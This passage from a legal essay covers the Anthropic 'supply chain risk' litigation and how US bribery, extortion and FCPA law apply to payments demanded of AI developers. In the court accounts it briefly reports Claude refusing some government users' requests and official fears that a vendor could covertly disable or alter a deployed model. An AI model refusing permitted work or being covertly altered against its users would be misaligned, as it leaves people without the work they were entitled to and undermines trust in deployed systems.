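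In April, the judges in Washington refused to suspend the other label, so Anthropic was still subject to it despite having a court order against the first. According to the Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military AI purchases during a war.

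### The ruling that the Pentagon retaliated

In her final ruling in August, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

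Her evidence on motive came mostly from the government's own documents. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The only written analysis behind the label was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also kept discussing sensitive projects with the company concerning its newer model, Mythos. Officials who expected sabotage would probably not have done either. The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act also suggests that they did not expect it, because the threat treats the company as essential to national security.

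The government had also narrowed its technical case. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The company submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not dispute this. A Justice Department lawyer argued instead that AI models are too large and opaque for the military to check as it would check hardware. Lin replied that this was equally true of other developers' models. She concluded that Anthropic's questions and public criticism set it apart.

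Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so it could stop buying Claude. But that freedom did not cover a ban across every federal agency, most of which have nothing to do with warfare, or an order that stopped private companies from dealing with each other. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin also found that the government had acted without giving Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and that Anthropic's open insistence on contract terms was nothing like the covert sabotage that the 2011 law describes.

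### The ruling that the Pentagon could exclude Claude

A month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other label. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company. But they found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department had responded with a $200 million contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic finally refused the contract term. The majority read Hegseth's insults as colourful language in a complaint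 about a contract.

Katsas and Rao also applied a broader statute. They read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without bad intentions. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry about whether the model would work when needed. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that constrained models might shut down during important operations.

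The Pentagon had some reason for concern. Michael said in May that the Pentagon had depended on a single AI vendor for its classified systems and would "never again" do so, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. But Lin's account makes the incidents look less serious. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the overseas case, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of the model while talking with a contractor, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

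The two courts disagree most directly about why the government acted. Katsas stressed that Anthropic's years of advocacy had brought no punishment until it refused the term, while Lin stressed that its months of private refusals had brought none until the dispute became public. Both are right about the dates, but the timing doesn't settle the question because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism.

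The scope of the measures is better evidence. A buyer who only wanted a model without restrictions would drop the supplier and might tell contractors not to use its model on the buyer's own work. The label that the D.C. Circuit upheld does roughly that. The buyer would gain nothing by stopping the housing finance regulator from using Claude, or an arms manufacturer from using it for payroll, though those measures make sense as punishment. Lin also quoted the government's claim in a filing that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever its contract allowed. If officials believed that, the company's signature would not have reassured them, so its refusal to sign can't fully explain even the narrower label.

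### Henderson's dissent and the next supplier

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have struck down the label without deciding the free speech question. At the hearing, she had called it "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Courthouse News. The CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, summarises her reasoning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Henderson argued that Congress wrote the 2018 law to deal with "nefarious actors" who use deception. If the law ignores intent, she wrote, a contractor who is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable is "not only a risk but a certainty".

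The same would apply to whichever company replaced Anthropic. It would have to drop any usage restrictions the department disliked or face the same label, and it could not know in advance which ones those would be. Hegseth's offer to buy from someone else would then no longer be an ordinary customer's choice, since every seller would be negotiating under the threat of exclusion. The majority can reply that the statute requires the department to find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. That protects suppliers only if judges look closely at such findings, and the majority was inclined to defer to the Pentagon.

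On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Clearinghouse still listed as ongoing in November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

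### A formal order: the June export directive

By contrast, the Commerce Department issued an explicit directive on 12 June 2026, ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company complied by cutting off everyone, and the department withdrew the directive on 30 June. Because the order was explicit, nobody had to infer a threat from an official's tone. Anthropic complied because a department with power over exports had ordered it to, so there was no bargain to examine for bribery.

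A formal order can still be unlawful. An official may go beyond what the statute allows or use a genuine power to retaliate, and the company that received this directive was suing the same administration. Lawyers can at least compare a written order with the law behind it. But courts may be slow to help, because Congress has exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute that Lin used to strike down the first label. A company would probably have to argue that the order violated the Constitution or lay wholly outside the department's powers.

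Informal requests are harder to challenge. If a company agrees to give officials an early look at a model under the "voluntary" scheme announced in the same month, a court may have no order to review. Officials who expect to lose in court therefore have a reason to make an informal request instead.

### Pressured companies can still do wrong

When a court finds that an official acted unlawfully, the company is a victim of the state, but that does not settle whether it was right to give in. In *Bantam Books*, *Vullo* and *Murthy*, the plaintiffs were publishers, the NRA and social media users, not the companies under pressure. Each concession mostly harmed someone other than the company that made it. In *Vullo*, Lloyd's had already broken the law and, on the NRA's account, stood to gain from the arrangement. The justices could rule on Vullo's conduct without deciding whether Lloyd's had behaved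 well.

A company may have less of an excuse for giving in to pressure that is unlawful. A person pleading duress has to show that there was no reasonable alternative, and the more obviously illegal a demand is, the better the chance of stopping it in court. Anthropic got its first injunction 17 days after it sued. In a country with independent courts, a developer that abandons a safeguard without suing will find it harder to say that it had no choice. But this argument has limits, since the other court refused Anthropic any temporary relief, and smaller companies may not survive long enough to win.

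A concession can be wrong even when the pressure behind it is lawful. Even if a government may lawfully insist on an "all lawful uses" term, the surveillance that follows may, as Amodei argued, be legal only because the law is out of date. A developer that signs therefore has to justify its choice on grounds other than legality.

### Which of the four requests are lawful

Request 1, for $10 million in return for a licence that the developer has already earned, is unlawful in any system that limits officials to using their powers for the purposes for which they were granted. In the English case *Congreve v Home Office* (1976), the government had announced a rise in the price of a colour television licence from £12 to £18, and some people bought licences early at the old price. The Home Office threatened to revoke these licences unless the holders paid the extra £6. The Court of Appeal held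 that the Home Office could not use its general power to revoke licences to collect money that Parliament had not authorised. An official who holds up an export licence to fund the leader's favourite project has a weaker case, because the Home Office wanted the money for the public purse.

Request 2 is also unlawful in most procurement systems, which require officials to choose between bidders on published grounds connected with the contract. Governments may sometimes ask for more than the product, and some require foreign arms suppliers to invest in local industry. A developer could not complain about a similar rule that applied openly to every bidder, but Request 2 was made privately, about a project that the leader favours.

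Request 3 goes too far as worded because it covers all of the contractors' purchases from the developer. The ministry may itself stop buying from the developer because of the developer's surveillance ban, and Lin accepted this in the ruling. Whether the ministry may also stop contractors from using the developer's models on ministry work depends on the statute, and the two American rulings differ on that. It may not stop contractors from buying the models for unrelated business unless a law authorises it. Even a narrower request would be unlawful in the United States if the aim were to punish the developer for criticising the ministry.

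Police abroad may lawfully ask for a dissident's conversations if they are investigating a real crime and have whatever warrant the local law requires. They may not arrest the developer's staff to get those conversations, as threatened in request 4. Some governments would reply that withholding data from the police is a crime under their law, which would make the arrests ordinary law enforcement. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, forbids arbitrary arrest, and the UN committee that monitors it has said that an arrest can be arbitrary even when domestic law permits it. However, the committee can't free arrested staff overnight, and the developer has to decide tonight.

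## Bribery and extortion in US domestic law

An official can make an unlawful demand without committing a crime. But if a company responds by giving money or something else of value, US prosecutors can use two federal laws. Under the bribery statute, Section 201 of the federal criminal code, both the payer and the official may be guilty. Under the Hobbs Act of 1946, which covers extortion, the payer is normally considered the victim. Judges have largely merged the two crimes for officials, so the distinction now matters mainly to the payer.

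### What prosecutors have to prove

Section 201 applies to anyone who "corruptly" gives, offers or promises something of value to a federal official to influence an official act, and to any official who demands or accepts it in return for being influenced. The benefit can go to someone other than the official. The provision on recipients, which the Fifth Circuit quotes in a bribery case, covers anything of value taken "personally or for any other person or entity", and the provision on payers has similar wording.

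Acting "corruptly" requires a quid pro quo, which the Second Circuit described in *United States v. Alfisi* (2002) as giving something of value to procure a specific official action. A payment that merely rewards an official for a past decision is an unlawful gratuity, a lesser offence. The official act must also be a formal use of government power on a specific matter. Signing an export licence qualifies, but arranging a meeting with a minister does not.

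The Hobbs Act covers two kinds of extortion. Anyone can commit the first, which is obtaining property through wrongful force, violence or fear, and this may include fear of losing money. Public officials commit the second by obtaining property "under color of official right", which means taking a payment they are not owed, knowing it is made in return for official acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Robbery, Extortion, and Bribery in One Place* (2018) compares the first kind to robbery and the second to bribery.

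| | Bribery (Section 201) | Extortion by force or fear | Extortion under color of official right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commits it | Federal officials and the people who pay them | Anyone | Public officials at any level |
| Is a threat needed? | No | Yes | No |
| Position of the payer | Guilty if the intent was corrupt | Victim | Usually a victim, sometimes a conspirator |
| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 20 years | 20 years |

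Extortion under the Hobbs Act requires obtaining property, which limits the Act's use against some of the pressure on AI companies. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court held that trying to force a lawyer to recommend an investment was not extortion, because a recommendation is not property that the victim can transfer to the extortionist. A ministry that forces a developer to drop its surveillance ban, as in Request 3, probably falls outside the Act for the same reason.

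### How extortion came to include bribery

Federal courts used to distinguish bribery from extortion by the payer's reason for paying. In *United States v. Addonizio* (1971), an appeals court wrote, "While the essence of bribery is voluntariness, the essence of extortion is duress". On that view, a payment could not be both bribery and extortion, and a payer who had acted out of fear was not a briber.

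The legal scholar James Lindgren concluded that bribery and extortion overlapped in the older law. Under English common law, officials committed extortion by taking money they were not owed for doing their jobs. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's definition included taking a fee "before it is due", which requires no threat. In Lindgren's reading, officials could be guilty without making a demand. He also found a New York defendant from the 1920s whom the courts had convicted of both crimes. The cases that lawyers cited to show that the crimes were mutually exclusive involved extortion by fear, not by misuse of office. According to City Ethics, the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout dates the merging of the two crimes to the mid-eighteenth century. She suggests that lawmakers were at first quicker to punish extortion because an official who extorts money from a citizen seemed more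 dangerous than a citizen who bribes an official.

Modern prosecutors revived the broad version of extortion. A year after *Addonizio*, the same appeals court upheld the convictions of several New Jersey officials in *United States v. Kenny* (1972) and said that extortion by an official required no threat, fear or duress. Six other appeals courts largely adopted this view within four years. In *United States v. Braasch* (1974), a case about Chicago police who collected "protection" money from taverns, the court said that payments made because of an official's position fell under the Hobbs Act, even if the same conduct was also "classic bribery".

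The case against the merger is strong, and Dan Webb, who had benefited from the broad reading when he led the prosecution in *Braasch*, helped to make it. *Limiting Public Corruption Prosecutions under the Hobbs Act* (Webb, Molo and Hurst, 1991) points out that the Act never mentions bribery and that no federal court applied it to an official who passively took a bribe until 1972. Congress passed the Act mainly to stop union members from forcing payments out of truck drivers, and its debates barely touched on officials. The paper also argues that the statute is ambiguous, and courts are supposed to read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

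Robert McCormick, a West Virginia legislator, supported a bill to help foreign-trained doctors who had not passed the state's licensing exams. During his 1984 campaign, he told their lobbyist that he had heard nothing from them, and he soon received an envelope with nine $100 bills. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court overturned his extortion conviction. The Court reasoned that politicians routinely ask for money from people their policies help, so a campaign contribution is extortion under color of official right only if it is made in return for "an explicit promise or undertaking". A contribution obtained by force, violence or fear is still extortion without any such promise.

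John Evans, a county commissioner in Georgia, took $7,000 in cash and a $1,000 campaign cheque from an FBI agent posing as a property developer who wanted land rezoned. The agent had started nearly all their conversations, and Evans argued that he had never demanded anything. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Evans v. United States* (1992). The majority relied partly on Lindgren's history and called common-law extortion the "rough equivalent" of taking a bribe. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that extortion had meant taking money under a false pretence of official right, so a briber who knew that the official was owed nothing was not a victim.

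After *Evans*, prosecutors no longer had to show that the payer was frightened or that the official had asked for anything. They still had to prove an exchange, but could do so with circumstantial evidence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hobbs Act*, a page from an archived manual for prosecutors. The law against extortion now punished officials for taking bribes but did not mention the people who paid them.

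Prosecutors filled part of the gap by charging payers with conspiracy. Two brothers who owned a struggling Baltimore repair shop paid police officers $150 to $300 for each damaged car they sent to the shop. As many as 60 officers took part, and by early 2011 the scheme supplied at least 90% of the shop's customers. One officer, Samuel Ocasio, argued that he could not have conspired with the owners to extort money from the owners themselves. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to three in *Ocasio v. United States* (2016), because the owners had shared his aim that police officers take money for official acts, even though the money was the owners' own.

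The justices also said that if a health inspector threatens to close a restaurant and the owner reluctantly pays, the owner has consented to the payment but has not joined a conspiracy. Justice Stephen Breyer voted with the majority but added that *Evans* "may well have been wrongly decided".

### Does being extorted clear the payer?

The restaurant owner in that example is safe from a conspiracy charge, but might still be guilty of bribery. Coar ruled in the Bagram contractors' case that a person can bribe and be extorted at the same time. Bribery depends on whether the payer meant to influence an official act, and someone who pays out of fear usually does. An appeals court that Coar quotes observed that anyone who "knuckles under" wants the extortionist not to carry out the threat. The court thought bribery law must make an exception for a victim who pays at gunpoint. Bribery law also does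 not cover payments to a person with no official duties. When a film company paid a union representative not to call a strike, a New York court found that the company was not trying to influence an official act.

A magistrate judge had held that economic coercion could never be a defence to bribery. Coar limited that ruling to the facts of the case, which left room for evidence of pressure in other cases. The contractors wanted to show that a soldier had cancelled one of their existing haulage contracts when they refused to pay him. They were entitled to that contract, but the prosecution concerned bribes for new contracts to supply bunkers and barriers. Coar decided that extortion over the existing contract could not excuse payments for new ones.

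Coar took the distinction between rights and favours partly from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Barash* (1966). David Barash, a New York accountant, was charged with paying tax agents to go easy on his clients' returns. He testified that one agent refused to look at evidence for a client's deductions and told him he would never get a case approved in that agent's group unless he paid $100 to $200 per audit. The trial judge told the jury that only a threat of death or serious injury could excuse Barash. The appeals court reversed his convictions, partly because this instruction was incomplete. It said that if an official threatens serious economic loss "unless paid for giving a citizen his due", jurors may consider the threat when deciding whether the payer had the intent that bribery requires. In a footnote, the court added that a jury could find that a payment made only to remove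 a roadblock does not "influence" an official act.

Evidence of a threat is weaker than a full defence because it only gives a jury a reason to doubt one element of the crime, intent. But it may make conviction harder, because prosecutors must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, whereas Keshia Dixon had to prove her own duress.

*Alfisi* shows how far a payer can rely on the rule. Mark Alfisi worked for a produce wholesaler in New York and paid a government inspector $50 an inspection. The inspector testified that he marked produce down in return, which let the wholesaler renegotiate the price. Alfisi claimed that corrupt inspectors had forced him to pay to get honest inspections. The Second Circuit held that even a payment for an honest inspection could be a bribe, because the statute covers payments to influence "any official act". The judges compared it to paying a judge for a verdict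 that turns out to be legally correct. They accepted that this reading might catch people facing "insistent extortionists", but thought the economic coercion defence, which Alfisi's jury had heard and rejected, reduced that danger.

Judge Robert Sack argued in dissent that a payer acts corruptly only by seeking to make an official do something the official should not do, or fail to do something the official should. His reading would fully protect a company that pays for a licence it has already earned, whereas under the majority's reading the company's defence would depend on a jury believing its account.

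Several other courts have rejected or doubted the *Barash* defence even where payers sought only what they were owed, and the appeals court above Coar had not settled the point. All of them deny the defence to payers who want a discretionary benefit. In *United States v. Miller* (1965), for example, the judges said that someone buying favoured treatment is not a victim of extortion merely because he fears losing it.

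*Third Circuit Weighs in on the Extortion Defense to Bribery* (Yannett, Hecker and Michaels, 2011) notes that defendants rarely raise extortion as a defense and succeed with it even less often. In the case it discusses, a landlord had rented out 16 apartments in a building approved for 15. Facing a penalty of $500 a day while he applied for permission, he arranged to pay an official $5,000 to overlook the violation. He was under financial pressure, but he had no right to have the violation ignored.

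### The law firms' agreements with Trump

The agreements that large US law firms made with the Trump administration in 2025 are a useful test case because the firms faced an official threat, provided services and had something to gain. Starting that February, President Trump issued executive orders against firms that had represented his opponents or employed people who had investigated him. The orders targeted the firms' security clearances and government contracts, and in some cases their access to federal buildings. Paul Weiss, which received one on 14 March, soon agreed to provide $40 million of free legal work for causes it shared with the administration, such as helping veterans and countering antisemitism, and Trump then revoked the order.

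Eight other firms reached agreements before any order named them, and the total rose to nearly $1 billion. Orpett and Pearce (2025) report in *The Law Firms' Deals with Trump Are Even Riskier Than They Seem* that it was unclear whether the terms were in writing. Trump spoke of using the firms to negotiate trade deals, and his advisers suggested that the firms might represent him or his allies in investigations. Four firms sued instead, and courts blocked the orders against them.

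Former prosecutors disagree about whether the agreements could be bribery. John Keller once ran the Justice Department's Public Integrity Section, which prosecutes corrupt officials. James Pearce worked there and for Jack Smith, the special counsel who investigated Trump. One of the orders targeted Smith's lawyers. Pearce's co-author, Natalie Orpett, used to be a lawyer at Jenner & Block, one of the firms that sued.

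Keller (2025), in *The Paramount and Global Law Firm Settlements With Trump Don't Constitute Bribery*, accepts that the firms "undoubtedly offered a quid pro quo" but argues that they gave it to the administration, not to Trump personally. Defence contractors also pay fines to avoid exclusion from government work, and those payments aren't considered bribes. Trump gained politically, but Keller thinks bribery requires private value. He cites the case of Rod Blagojevich, an Illinois governor who tried to swap a Senate appointment for a cabinet post. An appeals court overturned some of his convictions because it saw the proposed swap as a trade of political favours.

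There is support for reading "other entity" in Section 201 to exclude the government. The Congressional Research Service notes that Hobbs Act extortion does not cover conduct committed entirely for the benefit of a government body. If the government did count as an "other entity", any company that settled a fine to keep its contracts could face a bribery charge.

Money can also go to a third party instead of the government or the official. According to the U.S. Department of Justice manual, most courts allow a Hobbs Act case over such payments if there was a quid pro quo. The law firms' free work was for outside causes, not the Treasury. If it went to a veterans' charity that Trump had chosen, the statute's words could cover it, and if it went to defending Trump's allies, the benefit would look private. The Blagojevich case helps Keller less than he suggests, because that case involved trading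 one government appointment for another, while the law firms were private businesses.

Contractors' fines are also an imperfect comparison because a contractor usually settles a claim that the government has some legal basis to bring. Judges found the orders against the law firms unconstitutional, so the administration was giving up something it had no right to do. Keller condemns the orders too, but argues that using criminal law against political conduct would cause further harm.

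Keller also treats openness as evidence against bribery in a different case. The media company Paramount agreed to pay Trump $16 million to settle a lawsuit over a television interview while it needed regulators to approve a merger. Keller found no evidence that either side had linked the settlement to the approval, and thought that bribers rarely put their agreements in front of lawyers and the public. Openness is some evidence of innocent intent, but secrecy is not an element of bribery, and a president who expects never to face charges has little reason to hide a deal. The firms' agreements were also only partly open, since the sums were announced but the terms were vague.

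Orpett and Pearce start from the same quid pro quo, in which free legal work is the thing of value and signing or withdrawing an executive order is the official act. They expect the firms to claim they were victims of what a judge called a "shakedown". They reply, citing *Ocasio*, that a victim only acquiesces, whereas these firms appear to have negotiated the terms and then publicly defended them. Rival firms, some of them less powerful, faced the same threat and went to court.

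Active negotiation does not by itself show that a payer shares the official's purpose. A restaurant owner who talks a corrupt inspector down from $1,000 to $500 still does not share that purpose. The Baltimore garage owners did share the purpose of the scheme, because it brought them nearly all their customers. The law firms mostly wanted the threat to go away. Orpett and Pearce's argument is stronger for the eight firms that settled before they received an order. Those firms may have sought a deal, although they had already seen what happened to Paul Weiss. According to the *Hobbs Act* manual, some courts have let prosecutors charge a payer who is "truly the instigator", so it would matter who made contact first.

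The rival firms' conduct shows that refusing was possible, which would count heavily against a plea of duress. It is weaker evidence of whether the firms that settled had corrupt intent. The chair of one of them said the order would have destroyed the firm even if it had won in court. A jury could believe that and still think the firm should have sued.

Neither article discusses *Barash*, which may be the firms' best defence. The firms had no right to new government work, but they did have a right not to be punished for their choice of clients and lawyers. If they paid only to avoid an unconstitutional order, they were paying for something they were already entitled to, and they would have a complete defence under Sack's reading of the statute. The defence would be weaker if a firm had also bargained for favours, such as better treatment for its clients. On the public facts, a bribery prosecution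 of Paul Weiss would be hard to win. The case against the firms that settled early is somewhat stronger, but it depends on what they asked for.

A different administration could still investigate. Federal prosecutors normally have five years to bring charges, and Orpett and Pearce argue that each new piece of free work could restart that period. Competitors might also sue under the federal racketeering law, which covers patterns of bribery and extortion. A rival would have to show that it lost business, such as a client, because of the deals.

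### Requests 1 and 2 under these laws

Suppose the official in each request works for the US federal government.

In Request 1, the official is holding up a licence that the developer has earned. If the $10 million would enrich the leader, the official is guilty under both statutes. If the money would go to a private project that the leader likes, the "any other person or entity" wording still covers the payment. The result changes only if the project belongs to the government and nobody gains privately. In that case, the official would probably not have committed bribery or Hobbs Act extortion, but the demand would be as unlawful as the Home Office's demand for the extra £6.

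The developer in Request 1 has a defence based on *Barash*, but it would be unwise to count on it. Prosecutors would look for any discretion in the licensing rules, since an official who has to weigh national security is doing more than handing over what the company is due. They would also check whether the developer asked the official to speed up its next application or slow down a rival's, which would be buying favours. Even if it made no such request, a judge outside New York might not let the jury consider the defence.

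Request 2 is bribery by both sides if the leader or a private project would receive the money. The developer wants a contract it has no right to, so it is in the same position as the contractors at Bagram, and it is no defence that the official suggested the deal. If the developer works out the details with the official, it may also be a conspirator under *Ocasio*. Calling the payment a campaign contribution would be no defence either, because the official has promised a specific act in return, which meets the *McCormick* test. If the money went to a public programme, Keller's argument would give the developer a real defence to bribery, although the rival could still challenge the award.

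If one official made both requests, the developer couldn't use the held-up licence to excuse paying for the contract. It would be in a much better legal position if it gave the $10 million without any promise and only hoped the government would remember. Companies that donate to a president's causes usually describe their donations this way.

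## The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and its narrow exception for extortion

Section 201 covers bribes to US federal officials. If a minister in another country asks an American developer for $10 million, US prosecutors rely instead on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977. Congress passed it after a run of scandals, most famously the aircraft maker Lockheed's bribery of officials in Japan, the Netherlands and Italy. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had invited companies to disclose questionable payments without fear of punishment. More than 400 admitted to over $300 million in questionable or illegal payments, as the law professor Bruce Klaw (2012) recounts in *A New Strategy for Preventing Bribery and Extortion in International Business Transactions*.

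### What the Act forbids

The Act makes it a crime to corruptly offer, promise or give anything of value to a foreign official in order to influence a decision, get the official to break a duty or secure an improper advantage. The payer must also be trying to win or keep business, which Congress understood broadly enough to include bribing an official to lower a tax bill. The Act applies to US citizens, residents and companies, to foreign companies with securities registered in the United States, and to anyone who takes a step towards a bribe while on US territory.

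Ministers and police officers are foreign officials under the Act. *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, the main official handbook, written by the US Department of Justice and the SEC, also counts the staff of state-controlled companies. Prosecutors have applied the Act to bribes at a Malaysian telecoms company in which the finance ministry held only 43%, because the ministry could veto major spending and most senior officers were political appointees. American officials are never foreign officials under the Act, so it does not cover Nvidia's payments to the US government.

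The Act also covers payments through a third party if the payer knows that some of the money will reach an official. A payer who is aware of a high probability of this counts as knowing, unless they actually believe otherwise. But the Act does not forbid payments to a foreign government as an institution. The department has declined to act in several such cases. One, according to JD Supra, was a 1997 donation made directly to a government body.

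The Act also makes an exception for "facilitating" payments, which speed up a routine government action such as processing a visa. Congress accepted that people in some countries see these payments differently from Americans. The exception has no dollar limit, but a large payment suggests the payer wanted more than routine service. A decision to award business never counts as routine.

### Dynamite and market entry

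The exception for extortion comes from the 1977 Senate report on the bill, not from the Act itself. The senators did not want to punish someone who pays an official "to keep an oil rig from being dynamited". But they considered a company guilty if it pays because an official demands money as the price of entering a market or getting a contract, since at some point the company makes a "conscious decision" to pay, even if the official suggested it. A minority in the House of Representatives wanted a wider exemption for "payments made under duress to protect a business investment", but it did not get into the law.

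The most detailed judicial discussion came three decades later in *United States v. Kozeny*. In the 1990s Azerbaijan began selling off state companies, and its president had discretion over whether to sell the state oil company. Prosecutors accused the American investor Frederic Bourke of helping to pay Azeri officials so that the sale would go ahead and investors could take part. Bourke argued that the officials had extorted the payments. The FCPA allows a defence for payments that are lawful under the foreign country's written law, and the Azeri criminal code relieved a payer of responsibility if an official had extorted the bribe.

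In *Opinion and Order* (2008), the trial judge, Shira Scheindlin, rejected this defence because the Azeri rule excused the payer without making the payment lawful. The same article of the code also excused payers who reported a bribe. That provision was meant to help the state prosecute the official, which would be impossible if reporting the bribe made it legal.

Scheindlin left Bourke another defense. If he had evidence of "true extortion", she would tell the jury that it ruled out corrupt intent. But she followed the Senate's two examples in deciding what counted. Someone who pays for market entry, she wrote, "could have turned his back and walked away", unlike someone whose oil rig is about to explode. A jury convicted Bourke of conspiracy in 2009.

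Scheindlin treated duress as a separate defence, which helps payers in one respect. As in the domestic cases, a payer who can point to some evidence of true extortion only needs to raise a reasonable doubt about corrupt intent.

The Resource Guide describes true extortion as a demand "under imminent threat of physical harm" and does not excuse economic coercion. This wording leaves some doubt about whether threats to property alone qualify. The Senate's example involves an oil rig, which is property, but people usually work on it. According to the blog FCPAméricas, the exception covers threats to destroy or improperly expropriate a company's assets. Destruction fits the Senate's example, but a minister who threatens to nationalise a factory is not threatening physical harm in any ordinary sense.

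Walking away also requires a much larger sacrifice from some companies than from others. A company that has not yet entered a country loses only the business it hoped to do there, while one that has already built a factory there may have to abandon it. The law expects both to refuse the demand, which is consistent with the general rule on duress.

### The detained ship's captain

A company unsure about a planned payment can ask the U.S. Department of Justice whether it would prosecute. An American shipowner did this in October 2021, and the department's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Review Opinion Procedure Release* (2022), known as Opinion 22-1, describes the case.

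While the ship was waiting for repairs at a full port, a shipping agent gave the captain the wrong coordinates, and he anchored in another country's waters. That country's navy took the ship into harbour, kept the crew on board and jailed the captain without questioning him or showing any legal basis for holding him. He received no treatment for his serious medical conditions. A go-between who claimed to represent the navy then demanded $175,000 in cash. If the owner did not pay, the navy would hold the men longer and seize the ship.

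The owner repeatedly asked for an invoice or a formal fine, but the go-between refused. The owner also asked other US agencies for help, without success. The department gave a preliminary answer within two days of first receiving the request and a full opinion in January 2022. It said it would not prosecute, because the owner was paying mainly to protect the captain and crew and so had no corrupt intent. The owner also was not trying to win or keep business, since it had none in that country and expected none. The department also gave weight to the owner's openness.

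The opinion binds the department only with respect to that shipowner. It is still influential because, as the law firm Steptoe noted, the department's opinions and the courts have rarely interpreted these elements of the Act. Dechert's *DOJ Issues Rare FCPA Opinion Regarding Liability For Extortion Payment* (2022) points out that the department's answer might have been different if the detention had clearly been lawful, the captain had been healthy or the owner had proposed the payment. The department warned that payments made under economic pressure may well be crimes, especially in countries where the company does business or hopes to.

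### Recording an extorted payment honestly

A company with a good extortion defence can still violate the FCPA by recording the payment inaccurately. The Act requires companies with securities registered in the United States to keep accurate records and adequate financial controls, with no exception for extortion.

The SEC enforced the duty against NATCO Group, a Texas maker of oil and gas equipment. In 2007 immigration prosecutors in Kazakhstan claimed that foreign staff at a NATCO subsidiary lacked proper papers, and threatened to fine, jail or deport them unless the subsidiary paid cash. The staff believed the threats, and managers in the United States approved the payments, which the subsidiary then recorded falsely. In 2010 NATCO agreed to pay a $65,000 penalty over its records and controls, but the SEC did not accuse it of bribery.

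The accounting rules put pressure on companies to be honest when they are most tempted to hide something. An entry reading "cash paid to police to prevent arrest of staff" may attract investigators, but it also supports the company's claim that it had nothing to conceal. The rules do not apply to a privately held developer, but they would if it listed its shares on a US exchange.

### Should the law excuse more payers?

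Klaw thinks Congress drew the line in the wrong place, because US law punishes extorted companies while the officials who extort them usually go free. A company that admits to a payment risks prosecution, and courts have refused to let extorted companies recover their money, treating them as the official's accomplices. This encourages companies that pay to keep quiet.

He proposes that Congress decriminalize paying bribes but require companies to report every demand from a foreign official and every payment above a set amount. Investigators would then classify each payment as willing or unwilling, depending on whether an official had used express or implied threats. Competitors could sue a willing payer, and foreign governments could prosecute it and cancel its contracts. An unwilling payer that told the truth would be safe from prosecution and private lawsuits, and could recover its losses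 if it had paid to protect an existing business. The United States would prosecute the official if the official's own country would not.

The Senate report's reasoning supports a narrow exception. Officials often raise the subject of money first, and they can nearly always make business harder for a company that refuses. If financial pressure were an excuse, most companies that pay bribes could claim it. Officials could even help them by phrasing each request as a threat, without risk to themselves if they expected never to face trial. A strict ban also lets a local manager tell an official truthfully that paying could mean prison in the United States, and a wide defence would weaken that answer.

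Compulsory disclosure meets part of this objection, because a company that has made a secret deal will not want to report it. The shipowner passed a similar test by telling the government before paying. But a company whose staff still live in the country may be afraid to report the official who threatened them. Klaw also relies heavily on foreign governments to punish willing payers, and a leader's own prosecutors are unlikely to pursue companies for enriching the leader.

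A narrower reform would avoid most of these problems. Congress could protect a company that pays to keep something it is already legally entitled to, provided it reports the demand at once. That would bring the FCPA closer to the *Barash* rule in domestic cases. It would help a company when an official blocks its finished factory until it pays, but not a company that wants a new contract.

### Prosecuting the official who asks

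Congress deliberately left bribe-takers out of the FCPA, and in 1991 an appeals court threw out charges against Canadian officials for that reason. The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act of December 2023 filled this gap by making it a crime for a foreign official to corruptly demand or accept anything of value in return for an official act, if the official is on US territory, or if the payer is an American person or company or has securities registered in the United States. Despite its name, the 2023 law does not require prosecutors to prove a threat.

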